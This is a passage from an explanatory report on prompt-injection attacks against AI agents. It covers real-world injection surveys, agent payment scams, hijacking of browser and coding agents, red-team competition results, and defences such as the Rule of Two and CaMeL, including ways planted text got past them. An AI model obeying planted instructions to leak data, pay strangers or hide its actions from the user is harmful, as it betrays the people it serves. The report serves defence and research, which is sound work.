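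Owners can usually cancel stolen credentials, unlike other stolen data. Credentials that expire within hours limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft, but an attacker may use those hours to gain longer-lasting access. In AgentCorruption, this included keys to other services, which may stay valid until someone replaces them, and a place in other agents' memories. If a company cancelled only the first credentials, the attacker would still have both.

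EchoLeak could have ended the same way if Copilot had retrieved a document containing a password. Employees sometimes put passwords in emails and shared files. The attacker would then have had to find the password and use it elsewhere, so EchoLeak itself would still have been only a theft. But a company investigating such a leak could not rule out a takeover until it knew which documents the attacker had seen.

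### Agentjacking: action before theft

An attacker can also take control of an agent first. In June 2026, the security company Tenet described "agentjacking", in which planted text causes a coding agent to run an attacker's code. A coding agent writes and tests software, often on a programmer's own computer, so running code is a normal part of its work. The attacker's code can use whatever permissions the agent has, so the attacker does not need to steal a password. The main result is an action by the agent, but theft may follow because programmers' computers often hold access keys and unpublished code.

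An attacker may not need to steal anything if the agent is already logged in. Zenity's Stav Cohen hijacked ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, through a single comment posted on the social network X. According to Zenity Labs, the hijacked agent sent phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts and placed an Amazon order on the victim's card. The attacker could spend the victim's money without learning the card number. Protecting stored passwords and card details would not have prevented this, because the agent could already use them.

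An attack can thus end in data theft alone or control takeover alone, but either can also be a step toward the other. AgentCorruption used stolen data to gain control, and agentjacking can use control to steal data. A defender who puts data theft first should therefore also protect against any action that could expose data, and one who puts takeover first should also protect any data that could give someone control.

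### The promptware kill chain

Security teams often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a sequence of stages that defenders can try to interrupt. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi apply the idea to attacks on language models, using seven stages. They call these attacks "promptware" because the attacks behave like malware but consist of instructions to a model. The last two columns below are an interpretation of how EchoLeak and AgentCorruption fit the seven stages.

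| Stage | What the attacker does | EchoLeak | AgentCorruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gets instructions into the model's context | Sends an email that Copilot retrieves | Sends a chat message |
| Privilege escalation | Gets past the limits on what the model will do | Not needed, as Copilot already had the employee's access | Takes credentials that carry the agent's permissions |
| Reconnaissance | Learns what is within reach | Has Copilot pick out sensitive material | Lists other agents and memory stores |
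| Persistence | Makes the attack last beyond one session | None | Plants entries in long-term memory |
| Command and control | Sends new instructions as the attack continues | None | Has agents check an outside address |
| Lateral movement | Spreads to other users, agents or systems | None | Uses the credentials on other agents |
| Actions on objective | Achieves the final aim | Receives company data | Copies conversations or controls answers |

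AgentCorruption fits only loosely into the second stage, privilege escalation. Brodt and colleagues mainly use that term for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. Zenity's agent revealed its credentials when prompted, and the attacker gained access through those credentials rather than through any change in the model. This is closer to the usual meaning of privilege escalation in computer security.

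Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents and found that at least 21 of the attacks went through four or more stages. In the table above, EchoLeak went through three stages and AgentCorruption through all seven. A longer chain gives defenders more chances to stop an attack, but the number of stages is a poor measure of harm. EchoLeak was critical on Microsoft's scale despite having only three stages, partly because an attacker had so little to do.

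Placing both data theft and unauthorised actions in the final stage suits EchoLeak, where the aim was to steal documents. But in AgentCorruption, the first theft came near the beginning, and the attacker already had some control over other agents before the final stage. An attacker with stolen credentials might copy the conversations and stop there, or might copy nothing and change the agents' answers. When the credentials are stolen, the company cannot tell which the attacker intends, so it has to prepare for both.

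## What attackers of AI agents attempt outside the laboratory

EchoLeak and AgentCorruption were demonstrations, so they show what attackers could do to an AI agent but not what they try. Most evidence of real attempts comes from searches of public websites for hidden instructions aimed at any agent that reads the page. These searches found thousands. Most would spoil an agent's output, restrict what it does with a site's content or make it promote something. Instructions to pay money or delete files were less common, and instructions to hand over data were rarer still. None of the search teams identified a victim.

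### Google's survey of April 2026

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages at a time, mostly from the English-speaking web. A program first picked out pages with wording typical of prompt injections. Most were articles and research papers about the subject. Google then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it looked out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

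Most of the real injections Google found fell into six groups. It did not class four of them as malicious: pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, attempts to rank higher in AI search results, and attempts to keep agents away. One site in the last group lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. The two malicious groups were data theft and destruction. Google found only a small number of theft attempts, and the example it gave was evidently a site owner's experiment. Several sites contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

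The number of pages in the malicious groups grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the page counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Some of the rise could also reflect differences in the size of the archive's monthly copies. Google also did not publish the share of pages with each aim.

Google judged the attempts unsophisticated. It found no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet put that research to use on a large scale. It expects this to change because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their own work. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. That fits Google's forecast,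 though developing tools does not show that the attacks have succeeded. Car theft offers a precedent, since ready-made devices spread electronic theft to people who could not have invented it.

### Counts by aim

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) provide the numbers that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 copy, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, and checked the matches to remove articles and tutorials. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Adding results from two services that scan the internet for servers brought the total to 15,387 injections.

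The table compares their counts with percentages that Unit 42 published in March 2026, based on detections by its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. The two teams used different categories, so the rows match only roughly. A dash means the team gave no separate figure.

| Aim | Injections (Khodayari and Acharya) | Websites (Khodayari and Acharya) | Share of detections (Palo Alto Networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
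| Spoiling the agent's output | 8,469 | 1,840 | 28.6% |
| Restricting AI access or reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 | 8.1% |
| Exposing AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | – |
| Promotion and search manipulation | 1,521 | 139 | 8.1% |
| Destructive commands | 157 | 24 | 14.2% |
| Getting past content moderation | – | – | 9.5% |
| Unauthorised payments | – | – | 6.2% |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | – |

Khodayari and Acharya counted some injections under more than one aim, and another 2,632 had no clear purpose. Unit 42 puts content moderation at 5.5% in its chart but 9.5% in its text, and the chart's shares add up to nearly 100% only with the 9.5% figure.

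Many of the people behind these injections are hardly attackers. Website operators placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, often to stop AI companies from copying personal or copyrighted material. Others were testing whether a visitor was human. An operator who feeds random numbers to a data-collecting program is sabotaging it, but may see this as self-defence.

Counting injections rather than websites also makes theft look rarer relative to destruction than it is. Destructive commands outnumbered theft attempts by 12 to 1, but they appeared on only 24 websites, while theft attempts appeared on 10. A single operator can copy the same text onto hundreds of pages, and 54 standard wordings accounted for 95% of the injections Khodayari and Acharya found. Still, the theft attempts were mostly minor. Nine of the 13 sought only the developer's standing instructions to the agent, and four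 sought other secrets.

Attempts at destruction made up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections but only about 1% of the injections in the larger study. Unit 42 works for a security company whose products presumably scan suspicious pages most closely, which may have raised its figure. It also published no total, so 14.2% could represent a few pages or many.

### Pranks and promotion

The pranks are mostly silly. One page in Unit 42's collection contains an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes cases that the security company Forcepoint published in April 2026, including a site with an instruction to write a poem about corn instead of answering. An agent that obeys wastes its user's time and perhaps some money, since AI companies often charge by the amount of text.

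Attempts to promote something can do more harm. Some are ordinary vanity, such as text on a personal website telling hiring software that the owner is extremely well qualified, or a spa's attempt to get only good reviews. But Unit 42 also found a site that impersonated a well-known betting company and contained instructions for AI models to recommend it as the official one. Another page advertised military glasses at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 believes this was the first known real-world attempt of its kind, and knows of no confirmed case in which such an attempt worked.

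If an agent recommends a phishing site, the harm comes later, when a person believes the recommendation and types in a password or card number. The false recommendation is a loss of integrity, but the agent itself has neither leaked data nor changed anything, so a defender who thinks only of data theft and takeover could easily miss it.

### Payments

Unit 42's twelve published cases include pages written to make an agent buy running shoes, donate money, pay for a subscription or send $5,000 to a stranger's PayPal account. Two of Forcepoint's ten cases also involve payments, and one of them is the same $5,000 request, so combining the lists would count some sites twice.

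*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report from the security company Zscaler, describes the most developed scheme. Someone built a website that looked like software documentation and filled it with search terms so that an agent helping a programmer would find it. The site's creator used hidden text to tell the agent that it had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The site accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and buyers who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake licence key. It offered human visitors the same worthless licence, so the scam could make money even if no agent fell for it.

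Zscaler traced ten such sites to one operator, including the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had described in March. The operation looks more like a business than a prank. A $3 charge is more likely to escape notice than a $5,000 one, and leaving text on a web page costs almost nothing, so under the model of criminal incentives even a low success rate could be profitable.

Zscaler tested the scheme in a closed environment by building an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and running it with 26 models. The agent paid with four of them: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler deliberately made the attack easier by setting no spending limit, but only a very low limit would have stopped a $3 payment.

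A second site in the report impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for agents to treat it as genuine. No model did so when Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site. When Zscaler left out the real site, two of the 26 models treated the fake as genuine, each in a different test. Giving an agent a trustworthy source for comparison may therefore help against false recommendations, but it would not have helped with the licence scam, because the software advertised there was itself fake.

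### Destruction and data theft

Unit 42 found one site that told agents to delete their database and another that told them to erase every file and overload the machine. A page in Forcepoint's collection told them to delete what seems to be a backup folder. These commands could do serious damage if a coding agent ran them with full permissions on a programmer's computer, but an agent that can only summarise pages could not run them. Whoever wrote them had nothing obvious to gain, which supports Google's view that most are experiments or pranks.

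One of Forcepoint's ten cases and one of Unit 42's twelve involve data theft. The Unit 42 case is a personal website whose copyright notice contains a request for a company's contact details. The Forcepoint case is a page whose hidden text contains a request for AI assistants to provide a secret access key. That text also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise, so the page may be a puzzle rather than a crime.

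Forcepoint and Google interpret such findings differently. Forcepoint's Sewani calls the $5,000 request a weapon ready for immediate use and thinks wording shared between sites suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Google saw mainly individuals experimenting. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Shared wording is weak evidence of organisation, because anyone can copy a well-known phrase from an article about prompt injection. Zscaler's ten linked sites are better evidence, though they suggest one busy operator rather than an industry.

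### Attempts and confirmed losses

Later accounts of an attack can report losses that the original source did not. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in an incident database and does not represent the organisation's official view. It describes Zscaler's two campaigns as "resulting in financial losses", but Zscaler reported none. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the price of the licence, and Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier scams. The only agents Zscaler saw make payments were its own, with no real money at risk.

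Evidence of crime against AI systems by other routes is firmer. In October 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported that attackers had built an AI agent to take over models that their owners had left exposed online, then used the models to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. A week earlier, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) described research by the security company Bitsight into a hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. The tool runs on stolen AI access keys, so the keys' owners pay for the computing.

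Control led to theft in the first case. The order was reversed in the second, as it was in AgentCorruption. The attackers also wanted free use of an expensive model, which neither "theft" nor "control" brings to mind. An owner who watched only for leaked files or unwanted actions might not discover the intrusion until the bill arrived.

Criminals also tamper with the software around agents. Forcepoint described in May 2026 how a group called TeamPCP turned LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, into a tool for collecting credentials. In July, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the security company ESET had seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets in public software collections. An agent that installs one of these is compromised even if it never reads a hidden instruction. Data theft is much more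 prominent in these cases than in the surveys of web pages, but a few news reports cannot establish how common it is.

### Why the surveys may miss data theft

Public web pages are a poor place to look for attempts to steal data from private agents. EchoLeak began with an email, the attacks on Copilot Studio and Agentforce began with a web form, and several attacks on Gemini began with a calendar invitation. Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages, doesn't collect emails, form submissions or calendar invitations. It also leaves out most social media, and a hostile website can show its instructions only to AI agents and give Common Crawl's crawler a harmless page.

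The searches are also more likely to find crude attacks because they start from known phrases, whereas the calendar attack Miggo demonstrated on Gemini used text that looked like an ordinary request. Khodayari and Acharya therefore describe their total as a minimum, and note that it leaves out instructions hidden in pictures and may miss those in languages other than English.

Victims may never notice that someone has copied their data, as with Volkswagen's exposed location records, whereas a $5,000 payment appears on a bank statement. Data theft could therefore be more common than destruction among successful attacks and still be reported less often. Security companies also choose which cases to publish, and striking attempts make better articles. Companies that run agents have an incentive not to publicize thefts that would embarrass them.

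Attackers' aims also depend on what agents can do. For years, most AI programs that read web pages could only summarise or index them, so a hidden instruction could achieve little more than a spoiled summary or free advertising. Khodayari and Acharya found that attackers aimed theft attempts and destructive commands mainly at customer-support agents, which may have access to user data and company systems. As companies give more agents access to mailboxes and payment cards, attempts to exploit that access will probably become more common. The small number of theft attempts in October 2025 is therefore a weak reason to put data protection second.

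### How often the attacks work

Khodayari and Acharya tested 13 models on 100 of the injections they had found, asking each model to summarise the page containing the injection. Models given only the page's plain text followed the hidden instruction 3.9% of the time. When they also received the page's code, the rate fell to 1.1%, probably because the code revealed that the text was hidden. Small models followed the instruction most often, at 8% on plain text. In six cases a model pointed out the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test measured whether hidden text could change an answer, not whether it could cause a theft or a payment.

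Attacks work much better when someone designs them for a particular model. In its January 2025 tests of a 2024 model, the US government's CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, banks and travel services. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate, from 57% on a single try to 80% when CAISI tried each of five hostile tasks 25 times. If every try had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked. The lower figure means that the attacks failed nearly every time on some tasks but succeeded on others.

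These tests also allow a rare comparison between hijacking and data theft. The agent often ran a hostile program when told to, but seldom completed the theft of the user's five largest files. The number of steps may explain this gap better than the attacker's aim, because the theft task also required the agent to delete the originals and send a ransom demand, while running the program took far fewer steps. The gap is therefore weak evidence that control is easier to gain than data. A hostile program can also steal files once it is running, so the high success rate of that attack puts data at risk too.

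A much larger test followed in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and hide it from the user in its reply. In one scenario, attackers tried to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

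Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also paid the scammer in Zscaler's test. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email, shopping and home controls (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). The type of agent only roughly indicates the attacker's aim, because a tool-using agent can leak a file as well as open a garage door. Dziemian and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, that sorts attacks by type of harm, but it dates from 2024, before most of today's agents existed.

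The competition gave attackers some advantages. They could read the conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Most of the models also ran without the extra reasoning step that many people now use, which may make a model harder to trick. In one comparison, 30% of a set of proven attacks succeeded against the model Kimi K2 with that step, and 35% succeeded without it.

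A low success rate per attempt offers less protection than it seems to. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet attackers eventually succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios they tried on it. The attacks that worked on it also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios, across nine models. A criminal who finds such an attack can put it on many web pages and wait for agents to visit.

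All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of their makers have since released stronger ones, so the rates are a poor estimate of how often an attack would succeed against an agent on sale in December 2026. The differences between models will probably last longer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to these attacks, and concluded that the developer's training methods mattered more. A company choosing a model for an agent with access to private files or a bank account would need test results for that model, preferably with theft and harmful actions reported separately.

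## Which defences to build first

Attacks succeeded against even the most resistant model in Gray Swan's competition in about a third of the scenarios, so anyone who runs an agent has to decide what it should be unable to do once an attacker has hijacked it. Some specialists would first close the routes by which data can leave, and others would first restrict the agent's power to change things. A third group would redesign agents so that text from strangers cannot determine their actions, which would guard against both data theft and unwanted changes.

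### Data first: the lethal trifecta and Lockdown Mode

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", gives the best-known argument for starting with data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can put instructions in the content that get the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Taking away any one of the three prevents the theft. EchoLeak needed all three: a company's files, an outsider's email and an image link that carried data out.

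Willison names 17 cases of this attack on commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. A fixed rule can block an outgoing connection every time, whereas nobody can reliably make a model ignore hostile text. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past such a filter, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

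Vendors cannot do this for users who connect tools from different makers. A single tool may also supply the whole trifecta. Willison's example is a connector for the code-sharing site GitHub that could read strangers' public comments, open private code and publish changes.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies the same reasoning to a finished product. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for business customers in February and for personal accounts in June. With the setting on, ChatGPT browses only saved copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off agent mode, deep research, file downloads and most images in answers. OpenAI intends it for people such as executives and security teams and considers it unnecessary for most users.

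OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that even with the setting on, hostile instructions can still arrive in a saved web page or an uploaded file and distort an answer. The setting also does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The main objection to putting data first is that blocking the routes by which data can leave does not stop an agent from deleting a file, making a payment or unlocking a door. An agent that reads email and controls a lock but holds no private data passes Willison's test because it lacks one part of the trifecta, yet a stranger could open the door by sending it an email. Willison might accept this, since he presents the trifecta as an explanation of how attackers steal data, not of everything they can do.

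Supporters of the data-first approach can reply that blocking outgoing connections also blocks many actions, because an agent has to connect to an outside service to act on it. For example, Lockdown Mode disables shopping agents. On personal accounts, it also blocks changes to connected apps when those changes conflict with its protections.

The reply is weaker for company accounts, where administrators decide which actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to judge a change by who could see the result, and rates a change as medium risk if only trusted people can see it. That makes sense for the advice's stated purpose of preventing leaks. But by that test, deleting the only copy of a contract would also be a medium risk, because only colleagues would notice it was gone.

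### Control first: OWASP's list and the Rule of Two

In December 2025 the software security organisation OWASP (2025) published a list of the ten most serious risks for AI agents, prepared with help from more than 100 specialists. "Agent goal hijack" comes first, followed by tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) argues that security changed for good once AI began to take actions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights the principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, limited task requires.

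The list supports the control-first position less clearly than its top entry, goal hijack, suggests. Goal hijack is another name for an instruction hijack, which is a route of attack rather than an outcome. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate it with EchoLeak, a data theft, yet data theft has no entry of its own. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (2026) criticises OWASP's agentic threat categories for mixing methods with consequences, counting seven methods of attack, two consequences and one category that is both. An engineer who reads "memory poisoning" cannot tell whether to protect the user's location, money or peace of mind.

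Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers something more definite to apply. Meta lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent may have no more than two of these within one session, a continuous stretch of work that starts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

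Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but widened two of its parts. One now covers access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and the other covers changing something as well as sending data out. An agent that reads strangers' email and controls a door lock therefore has all three properties and needs supervision, although it lacks Willison's full trifecta. The rule treats control and data as equally good reasons for caution.

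In Meta's example, an attacker sends a spam email that tells an assistant to forward the contents of an inbox. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by keeping it away from real data. To restrict C, the developer could let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft.

The rule covers only one session, which leaves a gap because planted memories can outlast the session, as they did in AgentCorruption. An agent could read a hostile page on Monday, save a note from it, and follow that note on Tuesday in a new session that appears to have no untrusted input. Developers who use the rule should therefore treat saved memories as untrusted unless they know where each one came from.

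Approvals also annoy people, who learn to click "yes" without reading. Meta admits that users may blindly confirm a warning, and that approvals work poorly for background tasks. An assistant that asks before sending each of 30 emails a day makes about 11,000 requests a year, nearly all of them for harmless emails. Companies also have a commercial reason to ask less often. Willison noted that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which reduces approval requests, the default in its coding agent Claude Code for several paid plans.

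It is best for an agent to ask for approval only before rare and serious actions. Someone who unlocks a door remotely twice a week would get about 100 requests a year, and might actually read them. Approvals work better against hijacking than against data theft, because few people unlock doors as often as they send messages. Each request also has to show the important content, such as the stolen meeting details that Gemini wrote into a calendar event in Miggo's attack.

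### Shared cause first: least privilege and CaMeL

Data theft and control takeover often have the same cause: an agent has more authority than its task needs and lets untrusted text decide how to use it. Least privilege addresses the excess authority. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing a contract is not part of processing invoices, so the agent should have to ask first.

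OpenAI recommends temporary credentials that work only for the task at hand, with a separate check by the system the agent is trying to use. It also suggests judging an agent by the most serious action it can complete before another person or system has to make a decision, a measure that covers both data theft and hijacking.

With least privilege alone, an attacker can still misuse whatever authority the agent has. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, tries to prevent that too. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant between a privileged language model, which can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined one, which reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

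The split had a flaw, which Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can supply a different address, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker even though it follows the right plan.

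CaMeL handles such a request in four steps:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program, which might find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it.
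3. The interpreter attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, describes them as recording where a value came from and who may read it. An address taken from the notes keeps the notes as its source.
4. Before each use of a tool, a fixed policy checks the tags. It may allow the email if the address is already trusted, and otherwise refuse or ask the user.

Writing the program before reading anything mainly prevents control takeover, because text in the notes cannot add a step that unlocks a door. The tags mainly prevent data theft, because they catch a legitimate step that would send data to the wrong person. CaMeL does this without recognising an attack, so clever wording does not help the attacker get past the policy.

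Someone has to write those policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this and warns that frequent approval requests could tire users. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary people could manage such policies and hopes for sensible defaults.

### What later tests of CaMeL found

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in the first tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used, while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests confirm the security but show much greater drawbacks.

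*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a rival design on AgentDojo. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tests CaMeL with 15 freely downloadable models, most of them small. In a further test with eight of those models, the injected text also named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to use. CaMeL let through one of 7,432 such attacks, while 1,304 succeeded against undefended agents.

| Test | Successful attacks with CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | For comparison |
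|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) | SecureClaw completed 59 of 97 |
| Xu and colleagues | 20 of 13,935 (0.14%) | 24.9% | Undefended agents completed 59.4% |

These completion rates would make it hard to persuade people to use CaMeL, but they probably overstate how much usefulness a leading model would lose. Much of the trouble in Xu and colleagues' tests came from small models that could not write a working program. With eight of the 15 models, the final program failed to run in more than 15% of cases, and with one it failed in 68%. Because CaMeL repeatedly tried to repair programs, it also processed more than three times as much text as an undefended agent, which makes it slower and more expensive. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss of usefulness tended to shrink as models improved, and was modest for the strongest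 of the five models tested.

Xu and colleagues offer a simpler design, CapLite. It also fixes the agent's actions before the agent reads anything, but the permissions come from fixed rules instead of a program the model writes. The user must either name each recipient, amount or object in the request or confirm it. None of 13,935 attack attempts succeeded, and CapLite processed less text than an undefended agent. Yet it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, little better than CaMeL. Its guarantee does not cover the wording of messages or of the agent's final answer, so an attacker could still mislead the user.

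CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. CaMeL protected each agent separately. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinating agent passed it on in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

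Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data to each other separately. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. They ran their system without the policies that check tags, so a strict rule about outside recipients might have stopped the email anyway.

Memory is another weak point. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that a design which restricts untrusted text can stop tracking a hostile note once the agent has saved it, and may later treat the note as trusted guidance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen. The planner has to allow for many screens it has not yet seen, so its programs are much longer and have many more branches. An attacker cannot add a branch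 but may be able to influence which one the agent takes.

Copying only part of CaMeL's design may achieve little. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that checked an agent's commands to a computer, and attacks succeeded about as often as without it. That result does not apply to the full system, but it is a reason not to assume that any check inspired by CaMeL offers the same protection.

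### An assistant with mail, files and a door lock

Suppose an assistant can read and send mail, open the user's files and unlock the front door. The user asks it to summarise the morning's mail and send the plumber the boiler manual. One email, from a burglar, contains hidden instructions to send out a scan of the user's passport, unlock the door, and share a password the user keeps in a note, which opens the lock's app.

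If the assistant cannot send anything to outsiders, it cannot leak the passport or password, but an attacker can still get it to unlock the door. The user also has to send the manual themselves. If the assistant asks before sending each email or unlocking the door, all three attacks fail as long as the user checks the requests. But a hurried user might approve a message called "boiler documents" without opening the attachment.

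With least privilege, the assistant has no access to the lock while it handles mail and can open only the folder of household manuals, so the burglar cannot reach the door, the passport or the password. To unlock the door, the user starts a separate session in which the assistant reads no mail.

A CaMeL-style assistant writes its plan before it sees the burglar's email. The plan contains no step for unlocking the door, and any document can go only to the plumber's address. The assistant sends the manual without asking if that address comes from the user's contacts, but asks first if it comes from an email. The burglar might still trick the quarantined model into choosing the wrong file, and the plumber would then receive the passport.

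| Defence | Leaked files | Opened door | Stolen credentials | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking outgoing data | Stopped | Not stopped | Cannot leave, but the agent can still use its own access | No live web pages or replies to outsiders |
| Approval for each message or change | Stopped if the user checks the content | Stopped if the user reads the request | Stopped if the user spots the password | Frequent interruptions |
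| Least privilege | Limited to files the task needs | Stopped if mail and lock are in separate sessions | Stopped if the agent cannot read them | Setting permissions and switching sessions |
| CaMeL-style plan | Strangers receive nothing, but a trusted person may get the wrong file | Stopped unless the request includes unlocking | As for files | Fewer completed tasks, slower work and some approvals |

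For this assistant, separating lock control from mail access should come first. An open door could put someone in danger, and the separation would cause almost no inconvenience because people seldom need to read mail and open a door in the same task. Moving the password out of the files would cause little more, and it would protect the door as well as the data. The next step would be to require approval for mail to anyone outside the user's contacts.

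That order depends on the assistant having access to the lock. If it had access only to mail and files, the worst likely harm would be a leak, so restricting outgoing data would come first. If it could also make payments, a spending limit and approval for new payees would be near the top too.

A CaMeL-style plan offers the broadest protection, but an ordinary user cannot add one to a finished product, and it works poorly for some requests. If the user says "do whatever the plumber's email asks", the agent can't write a complete plan before reading the email. Chang and colleagues make a similar point about a document that tells its reader to send a report to an address. That instruction is an attack if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to follow the document's instructions.

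### What carries over from cars

The remedies that worked in cars have close counterparts in AI agents. Carmakers put a gateway between the entertainment system and the brakes, and an assistant's developer can deny the assistant access to the lock in any session that reads mail. In both cars and agents, a barrier can fail because it doesn't properly check what it lets through. The Nissan Leaf's gateway let through the message that turned the steering wheel, and the coordinating agent in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test passed on the instruction that leaked the applicants' data.

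A rule that exists only in an agent's standing instructions is as weak as Subaru's browser-based login check, because hostile text may cause the model to ignore it. OpenAI's guide calls such instructions "a weak defense". The company behind the lock can make its server require confirmation from the owner's phone, and nothing in an email can override that requirement.

Volkswagen's leak showed the value of collecting less data. An agent that can open only this month's mail cannot leak ten years of it, and deleting old notes from its memory leaves less for an attacker to steal. OpenAI says that even if an agent needs approval to send a message, sensitive records it has already read might still get out by another permitted route. It therefore advises companies to limit both what an agent can read and what it can send.

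### Where the comparison weakens

A gateway in a car can compare each message with a list because the car's control units accept a fixed set of commands, but no list could cover all the sentences an assistant may receive or write. Developers can list permitted tools and recipients, as CaMeL and CapLite do, but checking an email's recipient does not show whether its text is what the user wanted. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* points out that the car standard's methods also assume components that behave predictably. A language model may respond differently to the same text on different days.

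An agent's ordinary tools can also carry data out, for example when it puts stolen text into a calendar entry, a web search or a reply to a customer. A car's controls can't do this because a command to unlock the doors has no room for a year of location history. An engineer can therefore protect the car's commands and data separately. An agent's developer has to consider what its tools could do together, because a tool that is harmless alone may complete the trifecta.

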